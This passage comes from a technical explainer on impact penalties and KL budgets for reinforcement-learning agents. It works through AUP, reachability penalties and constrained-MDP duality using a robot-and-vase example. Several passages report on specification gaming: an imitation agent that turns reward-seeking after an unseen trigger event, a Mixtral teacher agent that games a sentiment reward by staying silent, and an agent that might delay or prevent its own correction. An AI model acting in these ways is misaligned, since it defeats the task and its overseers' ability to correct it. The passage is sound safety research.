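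Their main theorem concerns an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable hypothesis about the people it imitates and gives shorter programs more weight. For each hypothesis, there is another that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened, and then predicts that people will pursue reward as effectively as possible. If describing this switch takes Δ extra bits of program, the second hypothesis keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the weight of the first, because no past data can distinguish the two. An agent that switches when the event happens therefore diverges from the imitator by at most Δ bits, or about 0.69Δ nats, over its entire lifetime.

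Δ is small when the event and the reward are simple to describe, and it doesn't depend on how well the people behaved. More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They acknowledge that the ideal imitator is unrealistic, but think the failure of even such careful reasoning should worry designers.

They looked for a similar effect in a language model, Mixtral. The agent played a teacher in a chat, and its reward was the positive sentiment of the student's replies. Mixtral wrote those replies and was also the reference policy. Instead of a KL weight, the agent had a fixed KL budget for the whole 256-token episode, and its architecture prevented it from exceeding that budget.

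With a 20-nat limit, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model scored its silence as neutral, at 0.5 out of 1. Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once the transcript contained several empty replies, Mixtral itself was more likely to produce another, so continuing added little divergence. With a 10-nat limit, the agent did the same, but less successfully. GPT-3.5 rated the original model's teaching better than the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons, and better than the 10-nat agent's in 85%.

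Lengthening the episodes without changing the total divergence allowed lowered the divergence per token, but empty replies became no rarer with a limit of 10 nats and more common with 20. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to watch the total divergence instead of the divergence per token. The result supports the advice from the vase example, but it also shows that a modest total can be enough for a lasting change. A limit of 20 nats allows a single action with a reference probability of two in a billion.

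Replacing KL with total variation wouldn't help. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a cap on total variation, only actions that are optimal for the agent's flawed reward become more likely, even if the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy. In the four-action example, a cap of 0.1 lets the robot move 0.1 of probability from waiting to the shortcut. This raises its expected impact by 0.04, the most the first bound in this section allows. KL at least keeps an action impossible if it is impossible under the reference policy, whereas a cap on total variation can let it become possible.

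The proposed remedy is a more pessimistic imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it, and asks a person for help with the leftover probability. If those hypotheses include the true description of the trusted people, as they do with high probability, the imitator never gives an action more probability than those people would. The agent's divergence from the people is then at most its divergence from the imitator. No one yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently, and when the hypotheses disagree too much, the agent may have to ask for help instead of acting.

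## Does every impact weight correspond to a budget?

Every impact weight corresponds to an impact budget, because the policy a weight selects is the best of all policies with no more expected impact than it has. Going from a budget back to a weight is less straightforward, because for most budgets the agent has to randomize, and the weight alone doesn't determine how. An impact weight doesn't correspond to a divergence budget. In the four-action example, one weight leads to a policy that spares the vase and another leads to a policy that breaks it, but both policies have the same divergence from the baseline.

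### Total impact is a weighted sum

Let $d(s,a)$ be AUP's scaled penalty, and suppose the agent has finished learning the auxiliary Q-functions, so that $d(s,a)$ is a fixed number for each state and action. The total expected impact of a policy is then

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi \sum_t \gamma^t d(s_t,a_t) = \sum_t \gamma^t \sum_{s,a} P_\pi(s_t = s, a_t = a)\, d(s,a) = \sum_{s,a} \omega_\pi(s,a)\, d(s,a).$$

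The last step collects the terms for each state and action, which add up to the occupancy measure $\omega_\pi$. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) gives this derivation for any reward function. Total impact, like task reward, is therefore linear in the occupancy measure. If one policy has an impact of 0.1 and another 0.3, an agent that picks one of them by a fair coin toss at the start has an expected impact of 0.2.

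This fails while the agent is still learning the auxiliary values, because the weights in the sum keep changing. With the inaction baseline, the deviation also depends on the current baseline state, so the designer has to include that state in the description of the world. A KL penalty is not linear even with a fixed reference policy. Its total is

$$\sum_{s,a} \omega_\pi(s,a) \ln \frac{\omega_\pi(s,a)}{\omega_\pi(s)\, \pi_0(a|s)}, \qquad \omega_\pi(s) = \sum_a \omega_\pi(s,a),$$

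where the occupancy measure also appears inside the logarithm.

Maximizing task reward under an impact budget $B$ is a linear program:

$$\max_{\omega \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} \omega(s,a)\, r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{s,a} \omega(s,a)\, d(s,a) \le B,$$

$$\sum_a \omega(s',a) = \mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s'|s,a)\, \omega(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'.$$

Here $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states. The last line ensures that the agent visits a state only by starting there or arriving from another state. *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Tercan and Ozay, 2025) uses this form and recovers a policy from the solution by dividing $\omega(s,a)$ by its sum over all actions in state $s$.

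Attaching a multiplier λ to the budget turns the objective into $\sum \omega\,(r - \lambda d) + \lambda B$. At a fixed λ, $\lambda B$ is constant, so the problem reduces to an ordinary decision problem with reward $r - \lambda d$, which has the same objective as AUP. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) notes this reduction for constrained problems in general.

A short argument shows that every weight has a matching budget. Let $J_r$ and $J_d$ be a policy's total reward and total impact, and suppose π maximizes $J_r - \lambda J_d$. For any other policy π′,

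$$J_r(\pi') \le J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_d(\pi) - J_d(\pi')\big).$$

If π′ has no more impact than π, the bracket isn't negative, so π′ earns no more reward than π. Therefore π is optimal under a budget of $J_d(\pi)$. The argument doesn't use linearity. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources* describes multipliers as "fail-safe" because any solution they find is a true one, though they may miss some solutions.

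### Budgets between the steps

A decision process with finitely many states and actions has finitely many deterministic policies, and at every λ at least one of them is optimal. As λ rises, the same policy stays optimal until one with less impact replaces it, so impact falls in steps. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) proves this for a system with a cap on how often its sensors may transmit, using long-run averages instead of discounted totals. A budget between two impact levels requires a random mixture of the two policies that tie at the λ where impact drops.

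In the four-action example, the steps are at the two thresholds found earlier. The robot takes the shortcut when λ is below 4/7, takes the detour when λ is between 4/7 and 16, and waits when λ is above 16. Carrying the vase beats the shortcut only when λ is above 1.5 and beats the detour only when λ is below 0.2, so the robot doesn't carry the vase at any weight.

But if the robot must commit to a single action, carrying the vase is the best choice for any budget of at least 0.30 but below 0.40, because the detour earns less and the shortcut is over budget. If the robot may randomize, it can do better at a budget of 0.30 by taking the detour with probability 2/7 and the shortcut with probability 5/7. The expected impact is $\tfrac27 \times 0.05 + \tfrac57 \times 0.40 = 0.30$, and the expected reward is $\tfrac27 \times 0.80 + \tfrac57 \times 1.00 \approx 0.943$, compared with 0.85 for carrying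 the vase.

| Impact budget | Best policy, with randomizing | Reward | Weights at which it is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Wait | 0 | 16 and above |
| 0.025 | Wait or detour, half each | 0.40 | 16 only |
| 0.05 | Detour | 0.80 | 4/7 to 16 |
| 0.30 | Detour 2/7, shortcut 5/7 | 0.943 | 4/7 only |
| 0.40 | Shortcut | 1.00 | 0 to 4/7 |

The policy for a budget of 0.30 breaks the vase 71% of the time, whereas carrying the vase never breaks it. A cap on *expected* impact does not distinguish between them, so a designer who wants to rule out the gamble needs a different kind of constraint. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* studies a broader class, in which the constraint can apply to a function of total impact. If that function is 1 when impact exceeds 0.30 and 0 otherwise, and its average must be zero, the robot can't take the shortcut, so it carries the vase. No weight on expected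 impact would make it do that.

Restricting the agent to deterministic policies makes planning computationally hard. The blog post on constrained MDPs mentions that randomness is hard to justify where people expect decisions to be reproducible and explainable, but it also shows that checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard. With only an impact budget, doing nothing always satisfies the constraint, but finding the best deterministic policy is still hard, because deciding in which of many rooms to take a shortcut under one shared budget is the knapsack problem.

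Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, describe the same gap in deep learning. A fixed penalty coefficient can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the possible ones, and carrying the vase lies inside that envelope. Their simplest example minimizes $\cos x$ for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$, with $\sin x$ capped at some level between 0 and 1. A coefficient below 1 gives $x = \pi/2$, which exceeds the cap, and one above 1 gives $x = 0$, which satisfies the cap but makes $\cos x$ as large as possible. No coefficient gives the correct solution, which lies between these two points. Randomizing fills such gaps for a policy, but this remedy isn't generally available for a neural network's parameters.

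### Why the right weight may not be enough

At λ = 4/7, the detour, the shortcut and every mixture of them have a net reward of about 0.771. An agent trained at this weight therefore has no reason to choose the 2/7 and 5/7 mixture. It could take the shortcut every time, for an impact of 0.40, and still be optimal. *ReLOAD* (2023) calls it the "scalarization fallacy" to believe that solving for the right multiplier and then maximizing the weighted reward will solve the constrained problem. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example in which the constrained optimum takes one action with probability 2/3, while the weighted problem has a deterministic solution.

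Adjusting the weight automatically doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a training program raises λ whenever impact is over a budget of 0.30 and lowers it whenever impact is under. Whenever λ drops below 4/7, the robot switches to the shortcut, which pushes λ up again until the robot switches back. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows this in a simulation with two actions. The policy keeps swinging between its extremes if it changes quickly and the multiplier changes slowly, but it converges if the speeds are reversed. Ramirez and colleagues solve their cosine problem with a controller that damps the changes in the multiplier. Even a method that converges may exceed the budget during training. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) argues that an agent should ideally respect its constraint throughout training.

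The match between weights and budgets also depends on where the agent starts. Under a fixed weight, the best action in a given state doesn't depend on where the episode began, but under a budget it can, as Tercan and Ozay stress. Suppose the budget is 0.20. A robot that always starts in the room with the vase must randomize, taking the shortcut with probability 3/7. If it starts there only half the time and otherwise has nothing to decide, the same budget allows it to take the shortcut every time it's in the room, since $0.5 \times 0.40 = 0.20$. A designer who tunes a budget on one mix of situations and deploys the agent on another has therefore in effect changed the weight.

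Tercan and Ozay use the dual of the linear program to show that if λ is the optimal multiplier at budget $B$, relaxing the budget by δ raises the best achievable reward by at most λδ. At a budget of 0.30, where λ is $\tfrac47$, allowing an extra 0.05 of impact can add at most $\tfrac47 \times 0.05 \approx 0.029$ to the reward, and the robot gains exactly that much. For an extra 0.20, the bound is 0.114, but the robot gains only 0.057 because it already takes the shortcut every time at a budget of 0.40.

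### Turner's two partitions

TurnTrout (2020), in *How Low Should Fruit Hang Before We Pick It?*, compares budgets and weights for an agent that picks one plan from a finite list. Each plan $a$ has a utility $u(a)$, which measures how well it does the assigned task, and an impact $I(a) \ge 0$. A number $R > 0$ sets how much impact the designer allows, under either of two rules:

$$\text{constrained:}\;\; \max_{a:\, I(a) \le R} u(a), \qquad\qquad \text{scaled:}\;\; \max_a\; u(a) - \frac{I(a)}{R}.$$

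The scaled rule is an impact penalty with λ = 1/R. In reinforcement learning, a plan's utility would be its discounted return and its impact the total discounted penalty. As $R$ grows, each rule switches from one plan to another, and so divides the positive numbers into intervals. TurnTrout calls the result a partition. With the four actions as plans, the intervals are:

| Plan | Constrained rule | Scaled rule |
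|---|---|---|
| Wait | $R$ below 0.05 | $R$ below 0.0625 |
| Detour | 0.05 to 0.30 | 0.0625 to 1.75 |
| Carry the vase | 0.30 to 0.40 | Never |
| Shortcut | 0.40 and above | Above 1.75 |

Every plan in the scaled partition also appears in the constrained one. Suppose the scaled rule selects a plan $a$. No plan can have more utility than $a$ with the same or less impact, because it would beat $a$ under the scaled rule at every $R$. The constrained rule therefore selects $a$ once $R$ reaches the impact of $a$. However, the constrained partition can also contain plans that the scaled one doesn't. Carrying the vase has the most utility of any plan with an impact of 0.30 or less, but the scaled rule never selects it because it adds too much impact for only 0.05 more utility than the detour.

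What decides a switch under the scaled rule is the exchange rate at the margin. A plan $a'$ with more utility than $a$, and at least as much impact, becomes preferable when

$$R > \frac{I(a') - I(a)}{u(a') - u(a)}.$$

TurnTrout illustrates this with jobs, treating hours as impact and dollars as utility. Mowing a lawn pays \$20 for one hour, and a newspaper route pays \$45 for four. The route averages \$11.25 an hour, but someone who could mow the lawn instead gets only \$25 more for three more hours, or \$8.33 an hour. They should take the route only if an hour of their time is worth less than that. In the vase example, the shortcut earns an average of 2.5 units of reward per unit of impact, but only 4/7 per unit beyond the detour. TurnTrout proves that once the agent has taken the better deal, the remaining one always offers less per additional unit of impact than it did from the start.

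### The buffer before a catastrophe

A designer who doesn't know the right $R$ can start low and raise it until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if useful plans become optimal well before catastrophic ones. TurnTrout calls a partition *α-buffered* if the lower bound on the $R$ at which a catastrophe can first appear is at least $1+\alpha$ times the upper bound on the $R$ at which a satisfactory plan appears.

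The criterion for a buffer rests on assumptions about impact and utility. No catastrophic plan has an impact below $I_{\text{cat}}$. The best satisfactory plan has utility $u_{\text{hi}}$, and a plan needs utility of at least $u_{\text{lo}}$ to be satisfactory. The satisfactory plans in the constrained partition have impacts of at most $I_{\text{sat}}$. Utility lies between 0 and 1, and some plan, such as doing nothing, has zero impact.

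The bounds follow from the exchange rate. The best satisfactory plan beats every plan with utility below $u_{\text{lo}}$ once $R$ exceeds

$$R_{\text{sat}} = \frac{I_{\text{sat}}}{u_{\text{hi}} - u_{\text{lo}}},$$

because its extra impact is at most $I_{\text{sat}}$ and its extra utility is more than $u_{\text{hi}} - u_{\text{lo}}$. A catastrophe adds at least $I_{\text{cat}} - I_{\text{sat}}$ of impact to that of a satisfactory plan and at most $1 - u_{\text{lo}}$ of utility, so it can't become optimal before

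$$R_{\text{cat}} = \frac{I_{\text{cat}} - I_{\text{sat}}}{1 - u_{\text{lo}}}.$$

The partition is α-buffered if $R_{\text{cat}}/R_{\text{sat}} \ge 1+\alpha$. If catastrophes have at least ten times the impact of satisfactory plans, and the utilities of those plans run from 0.4 to 0.7, the ratio is $9 \times 0.3/0.6 = 4.5$, so α = 3.5. (The post gives α as 4.5, but by its own definition that is the ratio.) A simpler criterion compares the catastrophe with doing nothing and guarantees a ratio of 3.

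These conditions are sufficient but can be far from necessary. Suppose the shortcut counts as the catastrophe and the detour is the only satisfactory plan, with $u_{\text{lo}} = 0.5$. The criterion guarantees a ratio of $7 \times 0.3/0.5 = 4.2$, while the true ratio is $1.75/0.0625 = 28$. If carrying the vase also counts as satisfactory, $I_{\text{sat}}$ rises to 0.30 and the criterion guarantees nothing, although the agent's choices are the same.

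In this example the scaled rule has a wider buffer than the constrained rule, whose ratio is $0.40/0.05 = 8$. TurnTrout prefers scaling partly because it tends to place catastrophes further along. But the constrained rule can have the wider buffer when the catastrophe has much more utility than the reasonable plan. Suppose the only reasonable plan has utility 0.1 and impact 1, and a catastrophe has utility 1 and impact 9. The constrained rule selects the reasonable plan for every $R$ from 1 up to 9. Under the scaled rule, the catastrophe overtakes doing nothing at $R = 9$, while the reasonable plan would only do so at $R = 10$, so the agent goes straight from doing nothing to the catastrophe.

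In a comment on the post, Donald Hobson gives an extreme version of this worry, in which a plan has an impact of $10^{50}$ and a utility of $10^{1000}$, and concludes that a constraint is better. TurnTrout replies that utility can't exceed 1 and that the penalty is fine if the theorem's conditions hold. In the smaller example, utility is bounded but the conditions fail because the reasonable plan achieves too little. So besides bounded utility, the designer needs a reasonable plan that does the task fairly well and an impact measure that assigns every catastrophe a far larger impact than that plan. TurnTrout acknowledges that any estimate of the ratio between these impacts will be informal.

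### A KL weight has no steps

With a KL penalty, the staircase becomes a smooth curve. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Write $\eta = 1/\beta$ and $A(\eta) = \ln \sum_a \pi_0(a)\, e^{\eta r(a)}$. The policy's divergence from the reference is then $D(\eta) = \eta\, \mathbb{E}_\eta[r] - A(\eta)$, where $\mathbb{E}_\eta$ is the average under that policy. Since $A'(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_\eta[r]$, two terms cancel in the derivative, and

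$$D'(\eta) = \eta\, \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}_\eta[r]}{d\eta} = \eta\, \mathrm{Var}_\eta(r).$$

Unless all rewards are equal, the variance is positive, so lowering β increases the divergence. With the earlier reference policy, which gives the shortcut a probability of 0.01, the divergence rises from 0 to $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ nats as β falls from infinity to zero. Each β matches exactly one budget between these two values.

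| KL weight β | Probability of waiting | Divergence budget |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.968 | 0.00005 nats |
| 1 | 0.930 | 0.020 nats |
| 0.2 | 0.262 | 2.09 nats |
| 0.05 | 0.000 | 4.33 nats |

The scalarization fallacy doesn't arise here because each β has a single best policy. In Ramirez and colleagues' terms, the penalized problem is strictly convex, so the right coefficient recovers only the constrained solution.

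An impact weight above 16 makes the robot wait every time, but no finite β makes it follow the reference policy exactly. If a robot that always waits shifts a small probability ε to the detour, it gains 0.80ε in reward and incurs a penalty of 0.05λε. Both are proportional to ε, so λ alone determines whether the shift is worthwhile. Shifting ε of probability from the reference policy to a better action also gains reward in proportion to ε, but the KL penalty grows only in proportion to ε², so the gain is always larger when ε is small enough.

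In a finite decision problem, there is always a threshold for λ above which the agent accepts no impact, because only finitely many deterministic policies need to be compared with doing nothing. Above this threshold, the agent may still act if a useful action has zero impact.

### From an impact weight to nats

We can test whether an impact weight corresponds to a divergence budget by measuring the KL divergence of each weight's policy from the same reference policy.

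| Impact weight λ | Policy | Scaled impact | KL from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 4/7 | Shortcut | 0.40 | 4.61 nats |
| 4/7 to 16 | Detour | 0.05 | 4.61 nats |
| Above 16 | Wait | 0 | 0.03 nats |

A divergence of 4.61 nats is consistent with any impact weight below 16, so we can't tell from it whether the robot breaks the vase. A KL budget of 4.61 nats also fails to reproduce the detour. No policy can diverge further than that from this reference, so the budget rules nothing out and the robot takes the shortcut.

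A budget of 0.03 nats doesn't reproduce constant waiting either. A robot that maximizes reward within that budget acts about 8% of the time and takes the shortcut about 3% of the time, three times as often as the reference policy. Its expected impact is 0.021, while constant waiting, the policy used to set the budget, has an expected impact of zero.

The relationship is worse with mixed policies, because a larger impact budget can mean either more or less divergence. As the budget rises from 0.05 to 0.40, the robot gradually replaces the detour with the shortcut. Its divergence falls from 4.61 nats to 3.91 when it takes each route half the time, then rises back to 4.61.

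Tilting the reference policy gives the two actions different divergences, but a budget large enough for the robot to always take the detour doesn't make it do so even most of the time. With the tilt for λ = 1 and a KL weight of 0.2, always taking the detour has a divergence of 4.84 nats and always taking the shortcut has 6.59. With a budget of 4.84 nats, the robot takes the shortcut half the time and the detour only a third of the time. That budget corresponds to a KL weight of about 0.09, which lowers the effective impact weight to about 0.46, below the threshold of 4/7. Reproducing the policy for the original weights would require a budget of 1.34 nats, and calculating that number requires both weights, the task reward and the impact of every action.

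## In what units is an impact weight measured, and how is it chosen?

An impact weight is measured in task reward per unit of penalty, because the agent subtracts the weighted penalty from its task reward. The unit of penalty differs from one penalty to another.

| Penalty | A weight of 1 takes 1 point of task reward for |
|---|---|
| KL | Each nat of divergence |
| AUP without SCALE | Each unit of auxiliary value gained or lost |
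| AUP divided by total attainable value | A change equal to everything attainable after waiting |
| AUP divided by a mild action's penalty | A change as large as the mild action's |
| RR | An average loss of reachability of 1, the maximum |

Because KL depends only on probabilities, a nat has the same definition in every environment, but KL doesn't measure what the actions do.

The impact units depend on both what actions do and how the designer describes the world. The description matters because RR is an average over the states the designer includes. In the world with two vases and four states, breaking one vase gives an undiscounted RR of 2/4. If the designer also lists four states that the agent could never have reached, the same breakage gives 2/8, and the weight has to double to have the same effect.

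The size of the penalty also depends on the baseline. The stepwise inaction baseline penalizes a broken vase once, whereas the inaction baseline penalizes it at every later step. With a discount factor of 0.996, a vase broken at the start of a 20-step episode incurs about 19 times as much total penalty under the inaction baseline.

### Rescaling the rewards

Turner and colleagues prove two results about how AUP responds when the designer changes the scale of a reward. The first concerns the auxiliary rewards. Replace each $R_i$ with $cR_i + b$, where $c$ is positive. Every policy's discounted total is then multiplied by $c$ and increased by $b/(1-\gamma)$, so the best policies stay the same and

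$$Q'_i(s,a) = c\,Q_i(s,a) + \frac{b}{1-\gamma}.$$

The penalty only uses differences between Q-values, so the constant cancels:

$$\text{PENALTY}'(s,a) = \sum_i \big| c\,Q_i(s,a) - c\,Q_i(s,\varnothing) \big| = c\;\text{PENALTY}(s,a).$$

Whether $c$ affects the agent depends on the choice of SCALE. If SCALE is the penalty of some mild action, it is also multiplied by $c$, so the scaled penalty doesn't change at all. If SCALE is the total attainable value after waiting, it becomes

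$$\text{SCALE}'(s) = c\;\text{SCALE}(s) + \frac{Nb}{1-\gamma}.$$

The factor $c$ still cancels when $b = 0$. But a positive $b$ increases SCALE without changing the differences, so it shrinks the scaled penalty.

In the four-action example, if γ is 0.996 and the designer adds 0.1 to both auxiliary rewards, each auxiliary value rises by $0.1/0.004 = 25$, and SCALE rises from 20 to 70.

| | PENALTY | Divided by 20 | Divided by 70 | Divided by the detour's penalty |
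|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 1 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 1 |
| Carry the vase | 6 | 0.30 | 0.086 | 6 |
| Shortcut | 8 | 0.40 | 0.114 | 8 |
| *Weights at which the robot takes the detour* | | 0.57 to 16 | 2 to 56 | 0.029 to 0.80 |

At λ = 1, the robot takes the detour before the change and breaks the vase after it. A designer could easily make this change by accident, because this version of SCALE requires positive auxiliary rewards, and adding a constant is the obvious way to get them.

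The second result concerns the task reward. If the designer replaces $R$ with $cR + b$ and also multiplies λ by $c$, then

$$cR + b - c\lambda\,\frac{\text{PENALTY}}{\text{SCALE}} = c\,R_{\text{AUP}} + b,$$

and the best policy stays the same. So if the robot's task reward is out of 100 instead of 1, the detour needs a λ between 57 and 1,600. The constant $b$ is harmless only if the agent goes on collecting it after the episode ends. Otherwise, a positive $b$ gives the agent a reason to put off finishing.

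KL weights follow the same rule. *IncentRL* (2026) penalizes the KL divergence between the distribution of outcomes and a preferred distribution. It notes that multiplying the reward and the KL weight β by the same positive constant leaves the best policies unchanged.

An impact budget doesn't depend on the scale of the task reward, but it depends on the auxiliary rewards, since adding a constant to them loosens the cap.

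### Weights that researchers have used

The published weights span more than five orders of magnitude, largely because they multiply different things.

| Experiment | Penalty | Task reward | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| RR paper's gridworlds | RR, AUP as an average, unreachability | 50 | Best of eight values from 0.1 to 300 |
| AUP paper's gridworlds | AUP with SCALE | 1 | 0.67 |
| Same gridworlds, RR for comparison | RR | 1 | 0.2 |
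| SafeLife | AUP as an average | Depends on the task | 0.001, rising to 0.1 |
| Two of the AUP paper's gridworlds, in 2022 | AUP as an average | 0.004 per step at the goal | 0.01 |

By the rule for task rewards, a weight of 0.2 with a reward of 1 corresponds to a weight of 10 with a reward of 50. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights, including 10. For each penalty in each environment, they chose the weight that scored best on the hidden performance function. This is a fair way to compare penalties, since each is used with its best weight. But it doesn't show that a designer could find the right weight without already being able to score side effects.

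Turner and colleagues used one default weight in all five of their gridworlds, then varied it for the version of AUP that learns without a model. In the box world, the side effect returned at small weights. Above λ = 1, the agent never finished the task by reaching the goal, because the net reward there is $1 - \lambda$. This limit is the same for any grid and any random set of auxiliary goals, but it comes from how the episode ends, not from the boxes. It equals the reward for reaching the goal, so a goal worth 50 would raise the limit to 50.

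Their off-switch world needs a weight above this limit. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, probably because the goal was then no longer worth reaching. So no single weight makes that agent both reach the goal in the box world and leave the switch alone in the off-switch world.

Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high λ and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is safe only if there is a gap between the λ at which the agent becomes useful and the lower λ at which it first causes a catastrophe.

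Comparing the weight in the 2022 experiments directly with the earlier one can be misleading. Turner and colleagues kept the discount factor of 0.996 but dropped SCALE, and the episode no longer ended at the goal. Attainable values can't exceed 250 at that discount factor, so a weight of 0.67 with SCALE amounts to at least $0.67/250 \approx 0.0027$ per unit of average auxiliary value. In the same units, the new weight of 0.01 could be up to 3.7 times larger than the old one, even though the number itself is 67 times smaller. The task rewards also differ.

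For SafeLife, Turner and colleagues raised the weight gradually because an agent penalized heavily early in training may learn to do nothing. They also tried final weights of 0.5, 1 and 5. The agent became more conservative at 0.5 and stopped moving as the weight increased further.

### Moving a weight to another environment

The two rescaling rules let a designer convert a weight when only the scale of a reward has changed, but a new environment usually changes more than that. In the four-action example, the lower limit on λ is the shortcut's extra reward divided by its extra impact, and both can differ in another environment.

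For instance, the safe route in Krakovna and colleagues' box world loses 2 points of a 50-point reward, or 4%. Turner and colleagues' version deducts no points for moving. If the safe route is two steps longer there too, discounting reduces its reward by only 0.8%. If each route also has the same impact in both versions, a fifth of the weight, adjusted for the size of the reward, would be enough to make the agent prefer the safe route.

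The auxiliary rewards can also change from one training run to the next. In SafeLife, a neural network supplies the default auxiliary reward, and Turner and colleagues caution that its values aren't comparable across trials. Without SCALE, a final weight of 0.1 can therefore correspond to a different penalty strength in each run. When they used a random projection as the auxiliary reward, they set the weight to 0.001.

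AUP's settings were tuned on one SafeLife task and reused on three others. The AUP agent's side effects were 28% of those of an agent without a penalty on the first task, and between 39% and about 75% on the others. This result is consistent with a weight that fits one task better than the rest, but the tasks differ in many ways, so the weight may not be the reason.

The 2022 experiments also used the same weight in two environments. Turner and colleagues drew 1,000 random reward functions and asked how well each agent would do if it had to switch to one of them after ten steps. In the box world, the AUP agent did better than an unpenalized agent on 78% of the functions. In a world with a person walking back and forth, it did better on 49%, and the researchers were unsure why the two worlds differed.

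Safe reinforcement learning has the same difficulty with weights on ordinary safety costs, which aren't impact penalties. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested eight fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in each of five environments. It set the upper limit at the largest weight up to which the agent kept more than 75% of the reward it earned with no weight. The limit was 1 in one environment, 10 in two and 30 in the other two, so the same rule gave limits that differed by as much as a factor of 30.

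### One paperclip of impact

In 2018, Turner proposed an early version of AUP with a unit that was meant to carry over between situations. The designer builds a device that makes one paperclip when the agent sends a signal. At every step, the agent estimates the penalty for sending that signal, and this number is the *ImpactUnit*. The designer then allows a budget of $N$ units, and the agent maximizes

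$$u - \sum_t \frac{\text{PENALTY}_t}{N \cdot \text{ImpactUnit}},$$

where the utility $u$ lies between 0 and 1. This is an impact penalty with $\lambda = 1/(N \cdot \text{ImpactUnit})$. It is also an instance of dividing by a mild action's penalty, so rescaling the auxiliary goals or adding a constant to them has no effect.

Because utility can't exceed 1, a plan with more than $N$ units of impact has a negative total, and the agent does better by waiting. $N$ is therefore an upper limit on impact, even though the formula uses a weight. Suppose making a paperclip has a penalty of 0.5 in the four-action example. The detour then has an impact of 2 paperclips, carrying the vase 12, and the shortcut 16. The robot takes the detour for any $N$ between 2.5 and 70. At $N = 20$, the shortcut is within the limit, but the robot still avoids it because its extra 14 paperclips of impact outweigh its extra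 0.20 of utility.

The unit needs safeguards because the agent can influence it. If the agent made paperclip production more disruptive, everything else would look smaller. Turner's proposal therefore gives any action expected to raise the unit a penalty of 1.01, which is more than the agent can gain. It also sets the unit to the smallest nonzero value estimated so far. If the device has no measurable impact, the formula would divide by zero, so the agent has to do nothing.

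The total penalty also depends on the length of a time step. Dividing one action into several shorter ones can raise the penalty but never lower it, because the sizes of the separate changes in attainable value add up to at least the size of the overall change. An action that lowers an auxiliary value by 3 and then restores it has a penalty of 0 as one step and 6 as two. The same $N$ is therefore stricter for an agent that acts in smaller steps, unless making a paperclip also takes more steps.

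Choosing a unit also doesn't determine how large $N$ should be. Turner proposed starting low and raising $N$ until the agent was useful, but he knew of no way to find the lowest level that is both workable and safe without relying on human values. He acknowledged the objection that people could be tempted to keep raising it. A budget of 70 paperclips is easier to picture than a weight of 0.57, but a designer still has to work out how many paperclips of impact a broken vase counts as.

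### The odds of learning the true goal

A second approach derives the weight from a model of the penalty's purpose. In the 2022 model by Turner and colleagues, the agent learns its true reward function only later, with probability $p$ at each step. The coefficient $c$ on attainable value is the odds of learning it at a given step, $p/(1-p)$.

The derivation takes two steps. As before, $\bar R(s)$ is the average of the plausible reward functions and $V(s)$ the average attainable value across them. The agent is still uninformed at step $i$ with probability $(1-p)^i$, and until it learns the truth it can expect $\bar R(s_i)$. It learns the truth at step $i \ge 1$ with probability $(1-p)^{i-1}p$, and from then on it can expect $V(s_i)$. The expected total is therefore

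$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma^i (1-p)^i\, \bar R(s_i) + \sum_{i \ge 1} \gamma^i (1-p)^{i-1} p\, V(s_i)\right].$$

Writing $\gamma' = (1-p)\gamma$ turns this into

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{i \ge 0} \gamma'^{\,i} \left[ \bar R(s_i) + \frac{p}{1-p}\, V(s_i) \right]$$

minus a term for the starting state, which the agent can't change. The baseline term in their formula doesn't affect the best policy either.

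The coefficient has no units because both terms are measured in units of task reward. If the agent expects to learn its goal after 100 steps on average, $p$ is 0.01 and the coefficient is about 0.01; if it expects to take two steps, the coefficient is 1.

In the four-action example, suppose the two auxiliary goals are equally likely to be the true goal and the task reward is their average, and consider only this one choice. The average attainable values are 10 after waiting, 9.5 after the detour and 6 after the shortcut. The detour beats the shortcut when the coefficient is above $0.20/3.5 \approx 0.057$, and waiting beats the detour when it is above $0.80/0.5 = 1.6$. So the robot should spare the vase if it expects to learn its goal within about 18 steps, and should wait if it expects to learn it within 1.6 steps. If it will never learn the true goal, the coefficient is zero and it should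 take the shortcut.

This gives the weight a clear meaning, but for an objective that uses signed differences in value, whereas AUP uses absolute differences. Turner and colleagues say that they haven't derived any existing method from their model and that choosing a baseline and a way to count changes remains "more of an art than a science". The weight of 0.67 can't be read as odds because it multiplies a fraction of attainable value. The derivation also changes the discount factor the agent should plan with, from γ = 0.996 to about 0.90 when $p = 0.1$.

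The paper's experiments don't test the formula as a way to choose λ. They reveal the true goal at step 10. If the goal were instead revealed with a constant probability at each step, with the same average delay, the formula would give a coefficient of $0.1/0.9 \approx 0.11$. The AUP agent used 0.01, with a rescaled task reward.

Another limit is the assumption that the agent's actions don't affect when the revelation happens, but a real agent might be able to delay or prevent its correction. The agent also needs a distribution over plausible goals, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to specify.

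### Weights from bounds and from feedback

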